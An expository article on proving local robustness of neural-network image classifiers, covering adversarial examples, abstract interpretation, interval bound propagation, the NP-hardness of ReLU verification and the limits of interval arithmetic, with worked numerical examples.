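# Verifying the local robustness of neural networks by propagating sets of inputs

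## What does it mean to check every slightly changed version of an image?

Local robustness verification means proving that a neural network gives the same answer on every input close to a given one. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Someone picks an image and sets a limit on how much each pixel's value may change. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no image within that limit gets a different label. Such a proof covers every image within the limit, while ordinary testing covers only the images that somebody tried.

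Proving that a network recognises cats would be more ambitious than proving robustness, but nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture show a cat. Albarghouthi (2021) makes this point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* and settles for properties that one can write down. Robustness is the most studied of these, partly because it applies whatever the picture shows. A faint change in brightness should not change the network's label for a cat or for any other object.

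Networks often fail even this test. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the first observation to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes that a person could not see could make a network mislabel an image. They called such images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a photo classifier from Google, by altering each pixel value by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

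Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. A unit in the network might multiply each of n pixels by a weight and add up the results, where the weights have average size m. If every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n. Because an image has many pixels, tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in the sum. An attack built on this idea fooled one of their handwritten-digit classifiers on 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on altered images cut that to 17.9%, but this didn't guarantee robustness, since a cleverer attack might do better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers kept proposing defences and others kept breaking them, which is why there is interest in proving robustness.

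### Scores, margins and regions

A verifier treats a classifier as a function f that takes a list of numbers (the pixels) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks finish by converting the scores to probabilities, but a verifier can leave this step out because it keeps the scores in the same order.

The network alternates between two kinds of operation. A linear layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, writes out a small network as an ordinary computer program. The program is a sequence of multiplications, additions and steps that set negative numbers to zero, with no loops.

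A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes:

h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2

y1 = ReLU(h1) and y2 = ReLU(h2)

If the original image is (1, 0.5), then h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and the network predicts class 1.

The margin is the score of the expected class minus the score of a rival, here 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. With ten classes there are nine margins, one for each rival, and the prediction holds as long as all nine are positive. Verifiers tend to work with margins directly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for instance, describes the practical task as finding a number that each margin provably never falls below. If that number is above zero for every rival, the prediction is proven to hold.

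It remains to say what "close" means. The maximum-change distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel:

‖x − c‖∞ = max over i of |x_i − c_i|

The distance between (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 2, because the second numbers differ by 2 and the first numbers by only 1. The perturbation region of radius ε around an image c is the set of all inputs whose distance from c is at most ε. For the example network, it is a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on (1, 0.5). A network is locally robust at c, with radius ε, if it gives every input in that region the same class.

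One can also define the region using straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which makes it round, or let only certain pixels change, or only let bright pixels get brighter. The maximum-change distance is convenient because each pixel can vary independently, but that doesn't mean it captures the changes that matter to people.

### Running the network on a set

The definition of local robustness has the words "every input" in it, and a region holds far too many inputs to run one at a time. Albarghouthi's way round this starts with a piece of make-believe. Imagine a version of the network that accepts a whole set of inputs and returns the set of all the outputs:

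f_s(X) = {f(x) : x in X}

This is the set version of the network. Let X be the perturbation region, and let C be the set of all score lists in which the expected class comes out on top. Local robustness now takes a single line:

f_s(X) ⊆ C

In words, the set of outputs lies entirely inside the set of acceptable outputs. This replaces a question about infinitely many separate runs of the network with a question about where one set lies, though it does not yet make the answer easier to compute.

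In the example with ε = 0.1, h1 and h2 stay positive across the whole square, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the network only turns and stretches the square. The outputs fill a diamond with corners at (1.3, 0.5), (1.5, 0.7), (1.7, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.3). Everywhere in the diamond, y1 exceeds y2 by at least 0.8, so the network is robust at this radius.

How large can ε get before that fails? The complication is that h2 can turn negative. Its smallest value over the square is (1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.5 − 2ε, which drops below zero once ε passes 0.25. For radii up to 0.5, h1 stays positive, so y1 is always x1 + x2, and only y2 needs two cases:

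- Where h2 is zero or more, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. The first input cancels out. The smallest x2 in the square is 0.5 − ε, so the smallest margin here is 1 − 2ε.
- Where h2 is negative, y2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2. But h2 is negative only if x2 is larger than x1, and x1 is at least 1 − ε, so the margin is above 2 − 2ε.

The smallest margin over the region is therefore 1 − 2ε, which occurs at (1, 0.5 − ε), among other points. It is positive exactly when ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the region includes (1, 0), where both scores equal 1 and the classes tie. At ε = 0.6 it includes (1, −0.1), where the scores are 0.9 and 1.1 and the prediction changes to class 2. (A real pixel cannot have negative brightness, but the inputs here are just numbers.) Every region with a radius above 0.5 contains inputs that the network assigns to class 2. The example network is therefore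 robust for every radius below 0.5 and for no other, and we can check any verifier's answers against this result.

### The three steps of a set-based check

One ReLU that could switch required considering two cases, and real networks have many thousands of ReLUs. The definition of f_s also does not provide a method for computing the set. Verifiers therefore replace the exact set with a somewhat larger one that has a simpler shape.

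The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Abstract interpretation establishes facts about all possible runs of a program without running it, by tracking a simplified description of the values its variables might hold. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 prompted the first large-scale automated analysis of this kind. A neural network is also a program, as Urban's rendering shows, and in 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied the theory to convolutional networks in *AI2*. These networks are common in image recognition, and earlier sound tools could not handle them.

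A family of shapes that a computer can store and push through a network is an abstract domain. The simplest is the family of boxes, which record only a lowest and a highest value for each number. Whatever the domain, Albarghouthi divides the work into the same three tasks:

1. Represent the region. Find a shape in the domain that contains every input in the perturbation region. A box does this exactly for the maximum-change distance. A round region has no exact box, so the shape has to take in some extra inputs at the corners.
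2. Propagate the shape. Push it through the network one layer at a time. Each kind of layer needs its own rule, which takes in a shape and returns a shape containing everything the layer could produce from it.
3. Test the result. Check that the expected class has the highest score at every point of the final shape.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the second step, but there is a short argument for trusting it. Suppose the shape before a layer contains every value that can occur there. The layer's rule never drops a possible result, so the shape after the layer also contains every value that can occur at that stage. Since the first shape is built to contain the whole region, the same is true after every layer, up to the scores. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes scalable verifiers this way, eight years after Gehr and colleagues.

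The final shape is an over-approximation: it contains every reachable output and possibly some that cannot occur.

### Why a failed check refutes nothing

The final shape, A, contains f_s(X). If A lies inside C, the set of acceptable outputs, then f_s(X) does too, so the region is robust. The extra points in A don't affect this conclusion because they are also acceptable outputs.

If A extends outside C, we can't tell from its shape alone whether any image in the region gets the wrong class. The part outside C might contain a real output, in which case some image does, or it might consist entirely of points that the network can never produce.

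Urban illustrates over-approximation with a bill. The items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85, which can be rounded up to €10, €40, €25 and €5, for a total of €80. Someone with €80 knows from the rounded total that they can pay. Someone with €78 can also pay, since the real total is €75.60, but they would have to add more carefully to find out.

Gehr and colleagues give an example closer to a network. Their function maps (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2), and the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The property to prove is that the first output is never below −2. It holds for all four inputs, whose first outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2. But the smallest upright rectangle around the inputs also contains (0, 3), where the first output is −3, so a verifier that uses the rectangle cannot prove the property. With a tighter, slanted shape around the same four points, the lowest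 first output is exactly −2, so the verifier can prove it.

For classifiers, the failure is usually that the score ranges overlap. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the final shape puts the score of class 1 between 0.1 and 0.2 and the score of class 2 between 0.3 and 0.4, so class 2 scores higher on every input in the set. If the second range started at 0.15 instead, the two ranges would overlap. Class 1 might then win on some input, or it might score 0.2 only on inputs where class 2 scores 0.4.

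Refuting robustness takes only one actual input in the region that the network assigns to a different class. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof has to account for every input in the region and may include more than those inputs, but a counterexample has to be a real input. A verifier can therefore prove the region robust, find a counterexample, or do neither. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines the verifier to return 1, −1 or 0 for these outcomes, respectively.

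### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a region robust when the region is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats these two properties as the most important way to classify verifiers for safety. Soundness matters more because an unsound verifier can certify a network that an attacker can fool, whereas a sound but incomplete one only leaves some regions undecided.

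Neither property is very useful without at least a good approximation to the other. A program could be sound by answering "inconclusive" to every question, or always give an answer by answering "robust" every time. The three-step check is sound if each layer's rule is sound, but it is not complete, so its usefulness depends on how often the final shape is tight enough to give a conclusive answer.

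Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* notes that complete tools are impossible for ordinary software because the general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer every such question about every program. Sound tools can therefore produce false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot happen. A ReLU network is simpler. It has a fixed number of units and no loops, and each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so there are finitely many cases to examine. A verifier for such a network can be both sound and complete, although in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every ReLU.

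## Why can the changed images not be tested one by one?

Most perturbation regions of interest contain far too many images to test one by one. Each region contains only finitely many images that a file could store, because computers use a limited number of brightness levels. Running the network on every one of these images and checking whether the label ever changes would therefore be a crude but sound and complete method if the region were small enough.

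MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a radius of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness steps, so each pixel can rise or fall by up to 25 steps, which gives it up to 51 possible values, including its original one. The choices for different pixels multiply, so the region holds up to 51^784 images, or about 10^1339.

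The true number is usually lower because pixels near black or white can change less in one direction. A fully black pixel has 26 possible values instead of 51, and images of digits have a lot of black background. But even for an all-black image, the count is 26^784, about 10^1109. Shrinking the radius also leaves too many images to test. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image. At a radius of 2/255, each number can take at most five values, which still allows up to 5^3072 images.

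| Permitted change | Images to test | Time at a million images per second |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel of a digit, to any other value | 199,920 | 0.2 seconds |
| Two pixels of a digit | 2 × 10^10 | 5.5 hours |
| Three pixels of a digit | 1.3 × 10^15 | 42 years |
| All 784 pixels, each by up to 0.1 | up to 10^1339 | 10^1325 years |
| All 3,072 colour values, each by up to 2/255 | up to 10^2147 | 10^2134 years |

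Exhaustive testing is practical for the first two rows. Someone concerned only with single-pixel changes can test all 199,920 images and get a definite answer without any theory. Exhaustive testing also works when one or two words of a sentence are swapped for listed synonyms.

### Rounding the inputs first

Enumeration also works when a network has few inputs and rounding them is acceptable. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, tried this on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for a grid of situations, then trained small networks to replace the resulting two-gigabyte table. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

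Jia and Rinard add a step before the network that rounds every reading to the nearest value in the original table. The table has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations. The network receives no other inputs, so checking these combinations covers every possible flight situation.

They trained their own networks, one with five hidden layers of 50 units and one with seven layers of 100. Running all 860,672 combinations took 0.384 seconds on the small network and 0.866 seconds on the large one. One safety property, which many verifiers are slow to check, involves only 60 combinations, and checking it took 0.002 seconds on either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one. The comparison somewhat favours enumeration,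 since ReluVal handles continuous ranges of readings and rounding changes the system under test. This hardly matters if the aircraft can fly with rounded readings.

The method works much less well for images. Even if a network rounded every pixel to black or white, the number of images to test would double with each pixel whose shade was close enough to the cut-off to cross it. Ordinary photographs have many such pixels, and the rounding would also discard most of the picture.

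### Why the corners are not enough

There are too many changed images to test even if we check only the corners of the region, where every pixel has moved as far as it can in one direction or the other. An MNIST digit has up to 2^784 corners, about 10^236, and testing only these would also give wrong answers.

A network with a single input x between 0 and 1 is enough to show this. Let the two scores be

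y1 = 0.3 + ReLU(2x − 1) and y2 = x

At x = 0 the scores are 0.3 and 0, and at x = 1 they are 1.3 and 1, so class 1 wins at both ends by 0.3. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, and class 2 wins. A test of the corners would have passed this network. (In the two-input example network, one of the corners does attain the smallest margin for radii up to 0.5, but nobody can count on that in general.)

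The smallest margin can also occur where a ReLU switches on or off. For networks with one hidden layer, it is enough to check the points where these switching boundaries cross each other or the faces of the region. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) checked these points for networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. Three planes fix a point in three dimensions, and there are 8,436 ways to choose three from 32 switching planes and six faces. With 784 inputs and 100 ReLUs, the same method would give about 10^499 combinations, before discarding those that never meet at a point.

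### What random samples show

When testing every image is impossible, testing a random sample can still give an upper limit on the share that the network mislabels. If a share p of the images in the region get the wrong label, the chance that n independent random samples all miss them is (1 − p)^n. This chance equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. So after n samples without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the region fails.

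Ten million samples without a failure therefore put the failing share below about 3 in 10 million. The region around the MNIST digit is so large that this share could still amount to about 10^1332 mislabelled images, and an attacker needs only one. Some methods do offer probabilistic guarantees of this kind, but local robustness allows no failures.

Random samples can easily miss a failure, as the example network shows. At a radius of 0.501, just past the point where the network stops being robust, the inputs it assigns to class 2 form a thin strip covering 0.1% of the square. A thousand random samples all miss the strip 37% of the time. When each input has more dimensions, the failing share can be far smaller. If a failure requires each of 20 pixels to be in the darkest tenth of its range, random sampling finds one on average once in 10^20 attempts.

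Sampling can still show that a claim is false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a collection of test problems for verifiers, including some that must be known to be unsafe. To make these, the developers ran networks on 10 million random inputs and recorded the highest output. The true maximum is at least that high, so any claim that the output always stays below that value is false. They needed a separate mathematical argument to construct the safe problems.

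### Searching for a counterexample

Attackers do much better than random sampling by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel changes. The standard search is projected gradient descent. It starts at some image in the region and repeats one update:

new x = clip(x − α × sign(gradient of the margin))

Each pixel moves by a fixed step α in whichever direction lowers the margin. The clipping, called the "projection", moves any pixel that has left the region back to the nearest permitted value. The search stops if the margin turns negative, and otherwise it can restart from a random point.

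On the example network at radius 0.501, the margin near the starting point (1, 0.5) is 2·x2, so the search lowers only x2. With steps of 0.1, the sixth step would take x2 to −0.1. Clipping brings it back to −0.001, where the margin is −0.002, so the search has found the thin strip.

The gradient only describes the slope at the current point, however, so following it downhill may lead away from the counterexamples. Suppose that a single pixel x starts at 0.5, may range from 0 to 1, and gives the margin 0.2 + x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.6). At the start the margin falls as x falls, so the search moves to x = 0 and gets stuck there with a margin of 0.2. The counterexamples are near x = 1, where the margin is −0.4. A random restart above 0.6 would find them, but in a region with hundreds of dimensions, the starting points that lead to a counterexample may make up a much smaller share of the region.

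Even a long search can miss counterexamples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 small networks to create test cases for catching faulty verifiers. They trained each network to give the wrong class at the planted points, but only by a slim margin, since a wide one made the points easier to find. They also trained it to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attack methods. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

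These networks had between 10 and 75 inputs, far fewer than a digit image. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs with the correct label, while the radii were 0.5 and 0.2. Failures are probably easier to find in networks where nobody has planted them. Still, a failed attack does not rule out a counterexample in the region.

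Verifiers usually start with an attack, a search for a counterexample, because it takes little compute and any counterexample it finds proves that the network is not locally robust. Some verifiers' searches are much more effective than others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 60 problems with planted counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 45 of them. PyRAT, which came third overall, found 7, and CORA found none.

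### Many inputs do not make a problem hard

It would be natural to conclude that verification is hard because regions are so big. But take the ReLUs out of a network and the difficulty disappears, although the region is as big as ever. Without them, the margin is just a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Its smallest value over the region is

margin at the original image − ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |w784|)

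by the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. (At pixels near black or white, the move is shorter.) A few hundred additions settle the matter for all 10^1339 images. More generally, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, checking a network without non-linear units reduces to linear programming, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

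ReLUs change this. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits Guy Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is slow. Here the solution is a counterexample, which takes one run of the network to check. Every problem in NP can be translated into an NP-complete one, so a fast method for verifying ReLU networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

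Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) therefore classes the complementary problem, deciding whether the network is safe, as co-NP-complete.

### A logical formula as a network

The proof works by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a formula whose variables can be true or false and asks whether any assignment makes the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, and every clause must hold. For example:

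(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks made from such formulas, under the name SAT ReLU. Each has a single hidden layer. The inputs are the variables, which can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the construction has three parts:

- Each clause gets one ReLU, which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the formula above they are ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and ReLU(a − b + c − 1). The second outputs 1 only when a and c are true and b is false, which is the one way to break that clause.
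- The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs. With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.
- The second output, y2, adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

The verifier then has to determine whether any input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The input a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 does, so the formula is satisfiable, and this input is a counterexample to the claim that the network never produces such outputs.

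The second output, y2, excludes variable values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the three alternatives in any clause add up to 1.5, so no clause ReLU switches on and y1 equals 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. But y2 is then 0.5 for each variable, which rules the input out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which gives the construction in full, notes that the corresponding test in the 2017 proof accepted every value between 0 and 1, and corrects it.

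A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) notes that one can rewrite any true-or-false formula as a list of clauses with only a proportional increase in length, so the three-alternative format is not what makes 3-SAT special.

The competition formulas had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10^30 assignments. Four tools still solved all 100 problems within a time limit of at most six hours for the whole set. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, and particular instances can be manageable. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, each found a solution for all 50 satisfiable formulas, but neither could prove that any of the other 50 had no solution.

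SAT ReLU has two output conditions, whereas local robustness against one rival class has only one, on the margin between the two scores. Soltanalian's version removes this mismatch by using a single output, with four ReLUs per clause. The maximum of that output over the box is exactly m/3 if all m clauses can be true at once and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. If the expected class has a constant score between those two numbers, the network is robust around an all-grey image, with radius 0.5, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The maximum in this network always occurs at a corner of the box, so knowing that only corners matter would not make verification easy.

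### How far the hardness extends

Hard cases need not depend on perfectly chosen weights. Soltanalian proved that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every network whose weights have been altered by a little random noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. The result applies to weights between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or so contradictory that at least a tenth of the clauses must fail. The gap between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m, and the noise has at most an e^(−m/8) chance of changing the answer. The theorem covers networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that ordinary trained networks are usually hard to verify.

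Making the network small in one respect doesn't remove the hardness either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard even when no layer has more than four units. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers networks with few inputs and only two layers. It turns the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph into a verification problem with about k inputs. Under standard assumptions, the running time of verification must therefore include the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs. As a result, verification can be feasible with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but infeasible with fifty.

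Other questions about networks are harder. Wurm considers backdoors, which are patterns planted during training that make a network misbehave on any input containing them. Detecting a backdoor requires deciding whether some pattern works on all inputs. For patterns with a fixed set of possible values, this problem is one level above robustness in the usual ranking of difficulty. If the weights can vary within small ranges, even a network without ReLUs becomes hard to verify, because unknown weights multiply unknown values.

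## How do intervals carry a whole region through a network?

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. It computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer. Together, the bounds describe a box, the simplest abstract domain. The arithmetic is much older than neural networks. Albarghouthi notes that scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors build up.

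Write [l, u] for all the numbers from l to u. A ReLU network needs only three rules:

- Addition. If x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [l′, u′], then x + y lies in [l + l′, u + u′].
- Multiplication by a weight. If w is positive, w·x lies in [w·l, w·u]. A negative weight swaps the ends, so −2 times [1, 3] is [−6, −2].
- Increasing functions. The lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input gives the highest, so f(x) lies in [f(l), f(u)]. ReLU turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3].

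A linear layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and checking the sign of every weight would be slow. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, instead describe the box by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. A layer with weights W and constants b then gives

new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

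where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. As for the radius, input i can move by r_i in either direction, which moves a weighted sum by at most |w_i|·r_i, and in the worst case all these movements add up.

Before a ReLU, the verifier converts back to lower and upper bounds. Each linear layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of the usual one, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) measured 0.058 seconds on an ordinary processor and less than a thousandth of a second on a graphics processor for a network with four layers of 1,024 units.

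### Why the bounds can be trusted

Interval addition is sound, meaning that the resulting interval contains every possible sum. If l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then adding the inequalities gives l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′. This holds however x and y are related, but if they depend on each other, the interval may also contain sums that cannot occur.

As with any abstract domain, if the rule for each step is sound, the check of the whole network is sound. Each rule has to be sound on every box, since the box that reaches a layer may be larger than the exact set of values there.

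Using the best possible rule for each step may not give the best possible result for the whole sequence, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*.

### Intervals on the example network

For the example network, the region has centre (1, 0.5) and radius ε in both directions. The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and there are no constants. The new centre is (1.5, 0.5), and both values have radius 2ε.

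| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | [1.1, 1.9] | [0.9, 2.1] |
| h2 | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| Score of class 1 | [1.1, 1.9] | [0.9, 2.1] |
| Score of class 2 | [0.1, 0.9] | [0, 1.1] |
| Lowest margin according to the intervals | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| True smallest margin | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.2, class 1 never scores below 1.1 and class 2 never scores above 0.9, which proves the region robust. At ε = 0.3, the ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive, although the network is robust for every radius below 0.5. In general, the intervals give a lower bound on the margin of (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε for radii up to 0.5. Intervals therefore prove robustness only for radii below 0.25, half the true limit.

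The ReLU only raises the lower end of class 2's range from −0.1 to 0. The test uses the upper end, so the ReLU does not affect the result. It is a coincidence that h2 becomes unstable just as ε passes 0.25.

### Values that share an input

At ε = 0.3, both score ranges are exact. Class 1 scores 0.9 at the input (0.7, 0.2), and class 2 scores 1.1 at (1.3, 0.2). These scores can't occur together, because x1 would have to be both 0.7 and 1.3. The box still includes the impossible pair (0.9, 1.1), because a box cannot represent the fact that both scores depend on the same x1. Before the ReLUs, the pairs that can occur fill a diamond with half the area of the box.

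Albarghouthi illustrates the problem with a tiny network that adds its input to the input's negation, so the output, x − x, is always 0. But if x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], and the addition rule gives [−1, 1]. Reaching the upper bound would require x to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. Researchers call boxes a non-relational domain because they bound each value separately, without tracking relations between values. Other shapes keep some of these relations but require more computation.

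Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss with little computation. When a network ends in a linear layer, as many do, a verifier can subtract one class's weights from the other's before it applies the interval rules. Suppose the scores are 2a + b and a + b, with a and b both in [0, 1]. Bounding each score separately gives [0, 3] and [0, 2], which only guarantees that the margin is at least −2. Subtracting first gives a margin of a, which is never negative. This does not help the example network, which ends in ReLUs.

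### How the excess grows with depth

The example network's linear layer maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Applying it twice, with no ReLUs, gives (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true radius doubles every two layers. The interval radius doubles at every layer, which makes the intervals 32 times too wide after ten layers and 1,024 times too wide after twenty.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formulas. For two linear layers, the exact radius is |W2·W1|r, while intervals give |W2|·|W1|r. The exact calculation multiplies the layers first, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Interval propagation takes the absolute values of the weights at each layer, before those effects can cancel.

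Each input affects each output through all n units of the hidden layer. The exact output width depends on the sum of these effects, which grows roughly as √n when the weights are random, because effects of opposite sign partly cancel. The interval width depends on the sum of their sizes, which grows as n. The ratio of the exact width to the interval width, which Mao and colleagues call tightness, therefore shrinks as 1/√n. For 500 hidden units it is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. For six linear layers with at least 500 units between each pair, the formula limits tightness to 0.056³, so the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide.

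Those figures describe networks before training and without ReLUs. Mao and colleagues also measured tightness in a trained four-layer network on CIFAR-10. For very small regions, it was 0.001 when they trained the network on attacked images at a radius of 2/255, and 0.80 when they used interval bounds during training.

Szász and Bánhelyi compared intervals with a method that stores a formula for each value, so that shared inputs can cancel. With input intervals 0.02 wide, the average output width on a network with three layers of 50 units was 4.70 using intervals and 0.62 using formulas. On a network with four layers of 1,024 units, the averages were about 1,089 and 1.20. The formula method also overestimates the true width, so the average interval width on the larger network was at least 900 times too large.

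Intervals are exact on linear layers only if nothing cancels, meaning that every route from a given input to a given output has the same sign. In the example network's margin, x1 enters once with a plus and once with a minus, while x2 enters with a plus both times, so all of the excess comes from x1. Requiring the same sign on every such route leaves little freedom in designing a network. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 overall effects, one for each input-output pair, and each is positive or negative. Mao and colleagues found that if the network has two linear layers and intervals are exact on it, its designer can choose only 19 of those signs freely.

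### Do accurate networks exist that intervals can verify?

How much intervals lose depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Consider a function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], intervals give [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. A network for which intervals give loose bounds may therefore have an equivalent for which they give tight ones.

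Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates f so well that interval propagation gives the lowest and highest values of f on every box of inputs to within δ. If f classifies with a margin of at least 0.5 throughout every region of interest, applying the theorem to the margin with δ = 0.1 gives a network that interval propagation will prove robust on all those regions.

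The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Each network clips its output, using 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to replace anything above 1 with 1, so it adds at most the height of its slice, however loose the intervals inside it are. If f stays well above or well below a slice throughout the box, the output interval of that slice's network is a single number. Errors arise only in slices near the lowest and highest values of f on the box, at most two at each end, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

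### Three points that intervals cannot fully separate

Two years later, the same three researchers published an apparently opposite result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). The paper considers three points on a line, where −2 and 2 should get a negative output and 0 a positive one. No ReLU network allows intervals to prove all three points robust at every radius below 1, the distance from each point to the nearest midpoint.

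The network's output must change from negative to positive at −1 and back to negative at 1, so by continuity it is zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two separate points, interval propagation gives an output interval containing that value for some box strictly between them. So for some box inside (−1, 1), the output interval includes 0, even though the true output is positive throughout. A larger box never gives a smaller output interval, so interval propagation also fails to prove that the output is positive on any region around 0 that contains this box.

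The function 1 − |x|, which can be written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), shows the problem. It is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. For the region of radius r around 0, however, each ReLU has the range [0, r], so intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 2r on the output. This bound proves robustness at 0 only for radii below 0.5.

Another network does better. It uses a step built from two ReLUs, of a kind that Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show intervals can handle exactly:

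S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9))

The step S(x) is 0 up to x = 0.9 and 1 from x = 1.1 onwards. The network 1 − 2·S(x) − 2·S(−x) gives the right sign at all three points. At radius 0.9, both steps are constant over each region, so intervals give exactly 1 around the middle point and exactly −1 around the others. Intervals prove robustness for any radius below 0.95. A steeper step would bring this limit closer to 1, but no step would make it reach 1.

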